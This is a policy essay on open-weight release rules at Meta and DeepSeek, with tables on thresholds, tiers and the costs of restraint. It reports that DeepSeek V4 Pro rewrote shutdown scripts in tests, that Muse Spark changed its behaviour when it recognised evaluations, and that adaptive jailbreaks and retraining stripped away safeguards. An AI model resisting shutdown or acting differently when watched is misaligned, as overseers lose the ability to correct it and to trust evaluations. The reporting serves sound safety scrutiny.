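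The rule for open weights is the most demanding part of version 2. Meta says that before it publishes a model's weights, it will train the model further in the dangerous subjects to estimate its maximum capability in them. It says it will also judge how well its safeguards work against attackers who can retrain the model. OpenAI did much the same with gpt-oss, but Meta has written the test down as a standing rule.

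That rule should make it very hard to publish any model that needs refusals to be safe. If retraining removed nearly all of a model's refusals, as it did with gpt-oss, the model would fail both the 40% mark and the 80% mark. On a strict reading, Meta can publish weights only if the model stays below the high level after an attacker has removed its refusals and taught it more biology. Meta leaves itself some room for interpretation, because it considers only "realistic" attacks and may take the attacker's costs into account.

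### Llama 4 and the closed Muse Spark

Meta released the weights of two Llama 4 models in April 2025, two months after publishing its first framework. In the model card, Meta described testing whether the models helped with chemical and biological weapons, but gave no results. It concluded that the models did not plausibly enable catastrophic hacking, but gave no scores. It also did not say which of the framework's three risk levels the models had reached. Outsiders could test the models, but they could not compare their findings with Meta's or tell how Meta had applied its thresholds.

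Llama 4 went badly for Meta. Critics alleged that its training data contained benchmark answers, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. Meta also hired researchers on pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

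The reorganised laboratory launched its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 and kept the weights private. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the Muse family would also include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

Meta disclosed far more about Muse Spark, a closed model, than it had about Llama 4. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is more than 150 pages long and is dated 28 April, 20 days after the launch. Meta rated the model's chemical and biological risk as high before safeguards. Muse Spark did substantially better than human experts at some tasks, including solving problems in laboratory work, and Meta could not rule out that it would contribute to an attack. After adding safeguards, Meta rated the risk as moderate or lower.

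Meta rated the risks from hacking and loss of control as moderate or lower, even without safeguards. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, on its first attempt, so it would very probably have reached 75% within ten attempts in at least one category. Meta went on to run harder tests, and the model scored zero on ten of them that simulate longer attacks.

Readers of the report can also compare some of the new pass marks with the results of the model Meta was about to launch.

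| Test | Meta's mark | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing hazardous biology requests | At least 80% | 98.0% | 75.4% | 95.4% | 59.2% |
| Honesty under pressure | At least 40% | 89.1% | 90.3% | 83.4% | 44.1% |
| Harmful actions as an agent | At most 50% | 47.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 51.4% |

The refusal results are impressive, although Meta tested its own complete product and reached its rivals' models through APIs, which may lack some of the safeguards in their apps. Meta's 50% limit in the last row is harder to defend, because two competitors' models had scored zero and Meta's own scored 47.7%. The framework is dated one day before the launch, and Meta had by then tested Muse Spark repeatedly during training. Meta may have had an independent reason for choosing 50%, but it looks as if it set the limit so that its model would pass.

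The timing of the whole revision raises the same suspicion. Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" a day before it deployed a model that its staff had rated high. The old rules would probably have allowed the launch too, once Meta had reduced the risk, but Meta would have had to explain why it was deploying a model whose initial rating called for "Do not release".

Meta published some embarrassing findings. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Muse Spark showed more awareness of being tested than any other model it had examined. Meta investigated and found that this awareness had affected the model's behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous abilities. Meta could have left these findings out if it only wanted to reassure readers, so its report is decent evidence of safety effort, and better evidence than its risk thresholds.

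### How Muse Spark Open could have passed

Meta's safeguards for chemistry and biology depended heavily on Meta running the model. Besides training Muse Spark to refuse harmful requests, Meta looked for people who repeatedly tried to misuse the service and monitored users' behaviour over long periods. This monitoring does not work for open weights. Meta also excluded tests of malicious retraining from its April report, which was reasonable because users did not have the weights.

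Meta kept updating the closed model. By June it had released a variant, Muse Spark Contemplating, and judged the same safeguards adequate, according to its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026). It then opened version 1.1 to outside developers through an API. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that when version 1.3 came out on 2 September, the company would not say whether it would publish the weights.

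On 15 October Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which it called "the open-weight version of Muse Spark". The name of an image file on the announcement page suggests that the open model derives from version 1.2. If so, Meta had already offered that version as a hosted service for at least six weeks.

Meta said it gave the model additional safety training because open weights carry particular risks, and that the results showed strong safeguards. It put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report "soon". It is unclear whether that report has appeared. In version 2, Meta gives moving a model from closed to open release as an example of a change that calls for a prompt update to the published assessment.

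The full report matters because the main question is what the model can do after retraining, and additional safety training does not settle that. If the April rating still held, the model without safeguards was high-risk in biology, and Meta's own rule required safeguards that would survive retraining. The model could still have passed in several ways.

Meta might have weakened the model's knowledge of dangerous biology, perhaps by filtering its training data. Of the possible explanations, this would be the best for the public, but the announcement does not mention it.

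Alternatively, Meta might have decided that the model added little to what people could already download. Its April tests partly support this. On tasks that represent real obstacles to making biological weapons, Muse Spark scored 50.0%, while the best of three unnamed open models scored 56.3%. The two tied at 92.0% on the practical side of carrying out an attack, and Muse Spark led by 66.7% to 53.3% on chemical weapons. Even if the model did add little, version 2 compares models with a world without general-purpose AI, so an existing open model should not have counted as an excuse.

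Meta might also have changed the thresholds. The October announcement refers to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", a name that does not appear in version 2. This could be a new title for the same rules or a third set of rules. The previous renaming came with new definitions for every level. Meta promised to record and justify every update in a change log, so the published text should show whether the rules changed. Until readers know which thresholds Meta used, they can learn little from the statement that "it met the thresholds".

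A useful full report would give biology scores for a version that Meta had deliberately retrained, and would cover the danger of new biological weapons. In April, Meta put off a full assessment of that danger because Muse Spark had no API, and said future deployments would trigger one. Publishing the weights gives outsiders much more access than an API does.

### Safety and sales

Meta does not appear to have said publicly that a threshold stopped any release. It held back Llama 4 Behemoth because the model disappointed its engineers. When Muse Spark received a high rating, Meta added safeguards and went ahead with the launch, which is how version 2 should work. This shows that the thresholds can change what Meta does, but not that they can make it give anything up. They may also have influenced plans that Meta never announced.

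Keeping the weights private in April fit Meta's safety rules well, since under version 2 a model rated high risk in biology and protected by refusals and monitoring should stay on Meta's servers. It fit Meta's commercial interests equally well, and those interests had changed. In 2024 Zuckerberg had argued that Meta could give models away because selling access to them was not how it made money. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* describes a model offered to outside developers through an API, so by then Meta had a hosted service to protect.

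Zuckerberg had prepared people for the change in a July 2025 letter about superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. He wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", which The Decoder read as a sign that Meta would keep its most advanced models private. On an earnings call the same day as the letter, Zuckerberg mentioned safety but also wondered whether publishing very large models mainly helped competitors. He had little to gain by admitting the concern about competitors, so it suggests that Meta would have considered closing its weights even if its safety staff had found nothing.

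A year later, Meta's emphasis had moved back towards openness. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg proposed "balance of power as the foundation of safety" and criticised the idea that AI is so dangerous that only a few institutions should control it. Meta published the essay together with an open model, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). The model was apparently Muse Glimmer, since NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists the model's release date as 10 August, the day ABC published its story.

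If one company controlled the only superintelligent system, everyone else would depend on its good intentions, and wide access would protect them. But wide access protects people much better against some dangers than others. A population with good AI can resist a domineering company more easily than a new virus, because making a vaccine for everyone takes far longer than releasing the virus. Meta's next actions were also hard to reconcile with its philosophy.

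On 12 October, Meta launched Muse Wonder through its API. *Muse Wonder* (Meta, 2026) presents the model as part of the company's most capable series. Constantin (2026) noted in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights. Three days after the launch, Meta released the weights of the older Muse Spark, giving away a model once it had a better one to sell. This schedule would have appealed even to a company with no interest in safety, because the free model attracts developers and the paid one keeps its advantage.

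Meta's decision to publish the weights in October is a better test of its rules than its decision to keep them private in April. In April its rules and its commercial interests both favoured keeping the weights private, so outsiders could not tell which had decided the matter. By October Meta had a commercial reason to publish, including the chance to claim the most capable American open model, and it did so even though its April rating in biology was a reason to hesitate. If the full report shows that the retrained model stayed below the high level, Meta kept to its thresholds under commercial pressure. If Meta did no such retraining, it failed to uphold them the first time they conflicted with its plans for open weights.

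### Meta as its own judge

The most common objection to documents like this is that the company decides when it has crossed its own risk thresholds. Version 2 at least names the people responsible. The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk assign the rating, and either can approve a deployment. But the director reports to the chief AI officer, whose main job is to build competitive models. Meta consults outside experts only "where appropriate", and nobody outside the company can veto a release.

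The definitions give these officials plenty of freedom, because two honest experts could look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model is a "material factor" in an attack. SaferAI, a French non-profit that grades AI companies' risk management, gave Meta 22% in July 2025, when the first version was in force. No company scored above 35%, so SaferAI's criticism applies to the industry as much as to Meta.

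Meta's best reply is that outsiders can check its conclusions once the weights are public. That is true for Muse Spark Open, though not for Muse Wonder. But retraining a model as large as Muse Spark Open is expensive, and outsiders can only do it after the release. Version 2 also promises staff an anonymous channel for reporting breaches and protection from retaliation. This may matter more than the wording of the levels, since employees are the most likely to know that a test was skipped.

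A written promise is useful even when it is vague. People could notice that Meta had removed the words "Stop development" because Meta had published them. Staff who want more time for tests can point to the document, and journalists can ask which level a model reached. This scrutiny makes a promise harder to break, which creates what are called tying-hands costs, and these grow as the promise gets more detailed. Version 2 plainly requires a retraining test, so Meta would find it harder to explain away a missing test than a debatable judgement about what counts as a substantial contribution.

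### A legal duty to follow the framework

Part of Meta's promise is now required by California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. The law almost certainly covers Meta, because it applies to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train a model with more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025.

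The Californian law makes Meta's October statement somewhat more credible than an ordinary claim in a product announcement, because falsely claiming to have met its thresholds could be illegal. The maximum fine is $1 million, which Meta takes in as revenue about every three minutes. An investigation would hurt more, because it could expose internal test results and messages.

The law also explains much of version 2. Meta's new threshold of 10^26 operations, written justifications for changes, reports to the authorities on internal use and protection for whistleblowers resemble legal requirements. Every large developer has the same duties, so these provisions are weak evidence of how much Meta cares about safety. The pass marks and the retraining rule are better evidence because California did not require them.

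In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for a safety framework from developers of the most capable models. The AI Act still requires the company to assess and reduce serious risks.

California law lets companies set their own thresholds. A developer can also change rules it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Meta could therefore lawfully rewrite its framework on 7 April and, on 8 April, launch a model it had rated high risk.

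## DeepSeek's 2026 conditions for publishing weights

On the evening of 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from AI. In it, DeepSeek said for the first time when it would keep a model's weights private. By the next day the document was gone from the transparency section of DeepSeek's website, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). No public explanation seems to have followed.

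DeepSeek may have taken the summary down to correct a mistake, or because someone objected to it. Users had saved copies and journalists had described the contents, so the conditions are public, though it is unclear whether they still apply. DeepSeek began the document by restating its commitment to open weights, but 观察者网 reports that many developers still worried it might stop publishing them.

### Separate approval for the weights

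DeepSeek offers its models as a hosted service and as files to download. Under the policy, it approves the two separately, so a model cleared for its website does not automatically qualify for open release, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek also tests every candidate for open release without the hosted service's safeguards.

The policy covers four areas of risk: cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Manipulation means using persuasion or deception to influence large numbers of people or important decision-makers. The journalist 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that, in each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

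DeepSeek distinguishes between a model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to do so and one that also has the tendency, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. This distinction is reasonable for a hosted model but less reassuring for open weights, because anyone who has the weights can train the tendency into the model.

### The three tiers

DeepSeek sorts each model into a tier by comparing it with the strongest model that people can already download and with the leading closed models.

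| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a sufficient safety margin, and the committee's approval |

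TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek assigns a model a tier in each risk area rather than using an overall ranking. A model could be L1 in chemistry and L3 in hacking, and the L3 rating alone would block the release of its weights. At L2, DeepSeek must also consider releasing the model in stages and prioritise safeguards that still work after people download it.

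The red lines come from version 2.0 of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute. Concordia's framework with Z.AI, which deals specifically with open weights, is a separate document. DeepSeek uses five red lines across its four risk areas. Each specifies the setting in which the model runs, who or what poses the threat, and which abilities would make the harm possible. For example, a red line might describe a downloadable model that can guide a small group with no training in chemistry through making a nerve agent.

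DeepSeek's red lines describe dangers, but it decides whether to do the red-line analysis based on a model's tier, which describes only how the model compares with its rivals. DeepSeek has also said that it will not release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. That presumably applies to L1 models too, but the L1 procedure does not include a red-line analysis.

The safety margin is the gap between the estimated risk and the red line, after allowing for error in the estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the red line is a 10% chance of some disaster and that testers put a model's risk at 6%. If their estimate could be off by five points, the true risk could be 11%, so there is no margin. If they put the risk at 3%, the true risk would be at most 8%, which leaves a margin of two points.

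DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no numerical limits, according to ChinaTechNews. It promises to record the margin internally but does not commit to publishing the full analysis. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports.

The ethics committee has at least seven members. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* says they come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that DeepSeek may invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek says the staff who test a model work independently of the staff who manage its release, but the committee that decides on the release includes people from the teams that build and sell the model.

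### How a hold can lapse

DeepSeek compares its models with other companies' models, so a model's tier can fall even if the model itself doesn't change. The table below shows an example, using an invented hacking test scored out of 100.

| Month | What happens | Best open model | Best closed model | DeepSeek's unreleased model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | DeepSeek finishes its model | 60 | 80 | 82 | L3 |
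| March | A closed developer launches a stronger model | 60 | 90 | 82 | L2 |
| May | A rival publishes the weights of an equal model | 82 | 90 | 82 | L2 |
| June | Another rival publishes a slightly better one | 84 | 90 | 82 | L1 |

In January DeepSeek finds no safety margin and withholds the weights. In March the model drops to L2, although no downloadable model comes close to it. In May it stays at L2, because that tier includes models that equal the best open one, but the committee now has little reason to refuse publication since attackers can use the rival's model. In June the model falls to L1, and DeepSeek can publish it after an ordinary assessment without any red-line analysis, even though its hacking ability hasn't changed since January.

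Real thresholds can rise this quickly. Kimi K3 scored 33.3% on Moonshot's exploit test. If it was the best open model at hacking in the summer of 2026, a model that scored 60% would have been L2 in August but L1 by early November, when Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro.

Critics of relative thresholds object that every release raises the limit for everybody else. If two developers take turns publishing a model three points better than the last, ten releases raise the level of freely available ability by 30 points. Because each release adds only three points, neither developer ever has to decide whether a 30-point rise is acceptable.

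DeepSeek has partly anticipated this objection. It says it will record the model's cumulative contribution to the risk for each identified danger, as well as its marginal contribution. That is better than recording the marginal risk alone, but it is unclear from the published accounts how much the cumulative figure counts in the decision.

Defenders of relative thresholds reply that withholding a model protects no one if people can already download a comparable one, as they could during the last few months that OpenAI withheld GPT-2.

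I think this reply is right when the two models really are equivalent, but equal test scores don't guarantee that. If each model solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks and 40 of those are the same, an attacker with both can solve 80, which is 20 more than with either alone. One model may also be much cheaper to run, so many more people would be able to afford the same ability.

The reply also justifies only the comparison with open models. In the March row of the example, DeepSeek relaxes its rules because another company has launched a closed model. DeepSeek could fix this by keeping a model at L3 until somebody publishes equivalent weights. Moonshot's aim of staying behind the closed frontier has the same flaw. Meta's April 2026 framework, as written, goes further by comparing models with a world that has no general-purpose AI.

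The least cautious developer mostly determines how fast the threshold rises. If every open-weight company followed DeepSeek's rules strictly, each would do a red-line analysis before publishing any model that raised the open frontier, and would keep dangerous models private. But if one company published a model beyond a red line, the others could then publish slightly weaker models without the analysis.

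### DeepSeek's releases and safety tests

DeepSeek has published its main models under the permissive MIT licence since R1 in January 2025. It used the same licence for its updated flagship, V4 Pro 0813, whose weights it put on Hugging Face on 13 August 2026, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026).

程 reports that in its new policy, DeepSeek counts its licence and acceptable-use terms among the safeguards for open weights, and says they cover the harms in its four risk areas. But the MIT licence doesn't forbid any use, so this safeguard doesn't currently exist for DeepSeek's MIT-licensed models. DeepSeek may intend to change its licence or add a separate use policy.

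DeepSeek was late to publish safety tests. The version of the R1 paper published in *Nature* in September 2025 included tests of how often the model gave unsafe answers. At about the same time, DIGITIMES relayed a *South China Morning Post* report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. Nobody outside the company seems to know what the evaluation covered or found.

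Experts told DIGITIMES that Chinese companies keep such results private because the authorities are alert to the dangers of AI and bad news could damage market confidence. American companies, by contrast, can use risk reports to help raise money. If so, comparing how much Chinese and American developers publish will exaggerate the difference in how much they test.

DeepSeek became more open in November 2026, when Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, an evaluation that DeepSeek had paid for. According to the assessment, DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia compared the model with its April predecessor and with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

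Concordia found that V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open and closed models in every area it tested. The model could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It scored above human expert baselines on some biology tests, and Concordia thought it might make laboratory troubleshooting easier for people with dangerous aims.

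The safeguards did less well. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Adding external guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, but a downloaded copy lacks those guardrails. Stan (2026) notes in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that the American research group FAR.AI had earlier called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle.

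Concordia also tested whether V4 Pro would let people turn it off. The model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Concordia advises caution about this result because the model often recognised that it was in a test. Still, a Chinese AI-safety group had reported in October that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

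DeepSeek deserves credit for paying for a report that it could not block and that contained unflattering results. But the report came out more than three months after the weights, too late to affect their release. Tencent, another Chinese developer, had two safety firms test its Hy4 model before releasing it that same month. Concordia also tested DeepSeek's model only through an API, so it did not retrain the model as an attacker could. OpenAI did retrain gpt-oss in this way before publishing it.

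### Which tier DeepSeek's models would have reached

Based on Concordia's findings, V4 Pro 0813 would have been L1 in every area, so DeepSeek could have released it in August without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval. DeepSeek also describes the model as "broadly competitive with the strongest proprietary models available", in a passage reproduced in FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*. These could both be true, because the L1 levels are about dangerous abilities rather than general performance.

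The tier depends heavily on the choice of tests. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 did worse than DeepSeek's technical report suggested on some tests that the report did not include, among them a hacking test. A company wants high scores when it is advertising a model, but it has a reason to prefer low ones when it is deciding whether it may publish the model. It can get low scores by choosing unsuitable tests or by making little effort to bring out the model's abilities.

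V4.1-Flash, a newer DeepSeek model, is a harder case. It scored far above Kimi K3 on Moonshot's exploit test, so it may have been the strongest open model at writing exploits when DeepSeek published it. If so, it would have been in at least L2. DeepSeek could show how it intends to apply the new rules by explaining which tier the model would have reached.

### What the promise has cost so far

DeepSeek has not named any model that it withheld under the policy, so it has given up very little. It spent some staff time writing the rules and setting up the committee, and it worried some of the developers who use its models. The rules will not stop it from releasing weights while its models remain L1. If DeepSeek built a model at the frontier, it could keep the weights private and still sell hosted access, and a company with no interest in safety might choose to do the same.

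Legal motives could explain much of the document. Under the EU's code of practice for the most capable models, developers should assess almost the same four areas, allow a safety margin and publish a summary of their framework where needed. DeepSeek was not among the code's first signatories, but it may want to show European customers and regulators that it meets the same standard. The committee's minimum of seven members matches China's 2023 rules on ethics review, which already require such committees for ethically sensitive AI research.

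Pressure from Beijing has also become a more plausible explanation since October, when China proposed export controls on some hacking technology. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent recently announced steps to reduce their advanced models' hacking ability, as Moonshot had done. Webster points out that China's main regulation on generative AI commits the state to emphasizing development and security equally. DeepSeek's mixture of openness and limits fits that commitment well. But these companies may instead be responding to the same danger, or copying one another.

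Outsiders can check only part of the policy. They can test the published weights and read the model card, where DeepSeek has promised to confirm that it assessed each new model, summarise the results and give its reasons for release. But they cannot check a safety margin recorded only internally, or find out about a model that DeepSeek held back without announcing it.

The summary's disappearance suggests that DeepSeek could also revise the rules. Readers would then have to compare the new version with saved copies to find the differences. Meta has promised a public change log, and California law requires Meta to justify its changes, but no similar duty seems to apply to DeepSeek's document.

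The policy has not yet reduced any risk. Its most useful part is probably the requirement to test open models without hosted safeguards, which gives DeepSeek a more realistic picture of what it is about to publish. None of the accounts mentions testing a version that an attacker has retrained, so DeepSeek could still underestimate the danger.

### What would make the promise costly

刘 doubts whether companies will keep voluntary promises like these when safety conflicts with their commercial interests. DeepSeek could answer that doubt by naming a finished model, stating its tier and withholding its weights while rivals gained users by releasing theirs. This would be stronger evidence if DeepSeek said at the start what conditions would allow release, because releasing the weights early would then break its word. Selling unrestricted access to the same model through its API would weaken the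 evidence.

Publishing test results would burden DeepSeek less and help outsiders more often, because it would apply to every release. DeepSeek could give the scores behind each tier, name the models it used for comparison and include results for a version of the model with the refusals trained out. Outsiders would then be more likely to notice if it chose easy tests. It could also promise to publish any test results that lead it to withhold a model.

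The terms DeepSeek gave Concordia are already a good arrangement for outside review, but DeepSeek would need to bring the reviewers in before it published the weights and let them retrain the model. A second reviewer would also be useful, because Concordia helped write the red lines DeepSeek now uses and would be judging models against its own framework. If DeepSeek agreed to wait for the reviewers' report before each L2 or L3 release, it would risk losing weeks to a competitor, and a careless company would be much less willing to accept that risk.

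## What each kind of restraint costs and what it shows

Most of the restraints in these eight cases put little burden on the developer, as with DeepSeek's conditions so far. The table ranks them by how much they reveal about safety effort, from most to least. gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro each appear twice because their developers did safety work and also delayed the weights.

| Restraint | Type of cost | Rough size | Rival explanation | Can outsiders check it? | Can the developer reverse it? | Effect on risk |
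|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering with measured results: Evo 2, ESM3-open | Sunk | Expert time and lost value to virologists | Custom in the field; for ESM3, paid models | Largely | Not in copies people already have | Moderate until someone retrains the model |
| Worst-case testing: gpt-oss | Sunk | Specialist staff and a lot of computing | Publicity | Largely | It can skip the next study | None unless a bad result changes the release |
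| Staged release with outside studies: GPT-2 | Sunk and installment | Nine months of staff work, few lost sales | Publicity | Mostly | At any time | Slight |
| Partial filtering: Kimi K3.1 Pro | Sunk | Staff time and a comparison model | Official pressure; advertising | Only in part | In the next model | Small |
| Withheld voice cloning: Kyutai TTS | Installment | A feature that beat most rivals | A related company's sales | Yes | At any time | Slight |
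| Delay for tests: gpt-oss | Installment | 25 days | Protecting paid models | In part | At any time | Unclear |
| Withheld image generation: Chameleon | Installment | Some goodwill | An ageing model | Yes | At any time | Almost none |
| Risk thresholds: Meta | Tying hands | Nothing until they block a release | Legal duties | The wording, but hardly the use | By publishing a new version | None shown for open weights |
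| Conditions for release: DeepSeek | Tying hands | Nothing so far | Rules in Europe and China | Hardly | By rewriting them | None yet |
| Delay after a hosted launch: Kimi K3.1 Pro | Installment | 12 days, perhaps a net gain | Hosted sales | Only its length | At any time | Almost none |
| Use rules: Llama, Muse Spark Open | Installment | A little lost adoption | Legal protection | Only the wording | By waiver | Slight, mainly through hosting companies |

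Filtering and testing rank first as evidence of safety effort because a careless developer has little reason to do them well. Such a developer can benefit from a delay or a licence clause, but not from training a second model just to check whether its filter worked.

The restraint at the top of the table is much stronger evidence of safety effort than the one at the bottom. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 developers invest seriously in safety. If those developers are three times as likely as the others to publish a study like OpenAI's, seeing one raises the probability that its developer is serious from 30% to 56%. If they are only 1.1 times as likely to ban harmful uses in a licence, seeing a ban raises it to 32%. Nobody has measured these ratios, so the ranking is a judgement.

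The top two rows could easily swap places, because filtering out viruses is becoming customary in biology, while few language model developers publish worst-case studies. Risk thresholds would move up the ranking if one led a developer to stop a release. The ranking rests on only one or two developers for each kind of restraint, so it partly reflects differences between companies.

Ranking these restraints by how much harm they prevent would give a different order. OpenAI measured a danger in its study but didn't remove it, whereas a licence that required hosting companies to screen for abuse could prevent harm.

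### What a delay costs

Nobody seems to have measured directly how a delay affects a model's downloads. A rough estimate can start from how long a new model stays ahead of its rivals.

That time is now short. NTIA's *Risks Benefits of Dual Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a US government report, quotes Stability AI's estimates that open models took about 28 months to catch up with GPT-2 and eight months to catch up with GPT-3.5. The GPT-2 figure is much too long, since the students at Brown published a comparable model within six months. But the gap has narrowed since GPT-3.5. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open models in 2026 trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on Epoch's index of general ability.

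The top score among closed models was therefore rising by about two points a month. If open models are improving at the same rate, a model released 25 days late falls about 1.6 points behind its rivals. A nine-month delay like GPT-2's would now leave it about 18 points behind, more than twice the gap between open and closed models. Few people would then want the model, so such a delay would be a much bigger sacrifice today than in 2019.

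Open models also overtake one another. Keenable's *Thirteen open-weight models over 30B now ship permissively* lists 13 large models whose weights came out between February and late August 2026, or one every 16 days. The inventory is automated, so it is only a rough guide, and it leaves out models with restrictive licences. Most of the 13 never led the field, so two examples from the autumn are better evidence of this. Kimi K3 was Moonshot's best open model for 100 days. On 15 October, Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open model, and Thinking Machines planned to publish a higher-scoring one about four weeks later.

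The estimate below makes three assumptions:

1. A model gains users at a steady rate while it leads, and none afterwards.
2. Rivals do not change their own release dates in response to the delay.
3. The developer does not improve the model while it waits.

The share of users lost is then the length of the delay divided by the length of the lead the model would have had.

| Delay | Loss if the lead would last 28 days | Loss if it would last 100 days |
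|---|---|---|
| 12 days, as for Kimi K3.1 Pro | 43% | 12% |
| 15 days, as for Inkling-Small | 54% | 15% |
| 25 days, as for gpt-oss | 89% | 25% |

People keep downloading models that have lost the lead, so the first assumption is too pessimistic. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open language models. Downloads of Meta's Llama models rose from 323.7 million in September 2025 to 476.0 million in March 2026, although Meta was releasing few new models. The larger gpt-oss model was postponed twice, yet its downloads were roughly 17 to 20 times the benchmark that Lambert and Brand set for models of its size. The delay clearly didn't ruin it, though it might have done even better if it had been released on time, and OpenAI's name probably helped.

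Use of hosted models can change much faster. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, Meta's share of open-model use fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later. The data cover only the ten most-used open models each month, so zero means none of Meta's models was among them. Meta had released Llama 4 in that time, but it disappointed people. Going a year without a competitive model evidently reduces use far more than delaying a release by a few weeks.

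The right-hand column is probably more accurate for a well-known developer. If it delayed a release by two to four weeks, it might lose 10% to 25% of the users it would have gained while its model led. A little-known company with a brief chance to be first could lose most of the users it would have gained.

A developer may lose no money by delaying the release of its weights, since it gives them away. If it sells a hosted version in the meantime, as Moonshot did, it may even make more money by waiting. So outsiders should check what was on sale during a delay before they count the delay as a sacrifice.

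### How rare published tests are

In October 2026 Reuters reported that developers had published safety results by launch for only nine of 857 Chinese AI releases. The figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California.

According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis looked at models that nine companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. A safety test result counted only if it was public and tied to a particular version of a model. It could concern harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous abilities (Antipov, *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, 2026).

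SemiAnalysis found such results for 31 releases, or 3.6%. Nine had them at or before launch, and 16 got them afterwards, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. The timing of the other six is unclear. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The remaining 13 apparently had some disclosure but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to a model.

The nine "risk assessments" covered less than the name suggests. Only four covered how safely the model behaved, and SemiAnalysis found tests of hacking or biological abilities in just three documents. Z.AI came closest to a proper assessment of dangerous abilities with GLM-5.3, which was also the best open model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability in mid-October. In another test, Epoch found that the model could produce working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published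 but not yet sent to users. Z.AI may well have tested more carefully than its rivals, but publishing results does not make a model less dangerous.

The 1.1% figure also has weaknesses. It covers both open and closed models, because the nine companies release both. The sample goes back to 2021, when AI developers everywhere published little about dangerous abilities, and it includes no American companies for comparison. The figure may also give small models too much weight. Alibaba's Qwen3 family alone has 66 models, according to Lambert and Brand, and few people would expect a separate safety report for each. A company may also test a model and keep the results private, as DeepSeek reportedly did in 2025.

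Because published tests are so rare, their absence shows almost nothing about any one developer. Suppose that each release came from a different developer and that 30% of them invest seriously. Even if all nine tested releases came from serious investors, the chance that a developer without published tests is serious would be

(0.30 − 0.0105) / (1 − 0.0105) ≈ 29%

That is barely below the 30% an observer would have started with. But a developer that publishes good tests stands out sharply. If publishing becomes normal, it will look less impressive, and not publishing will look worse.

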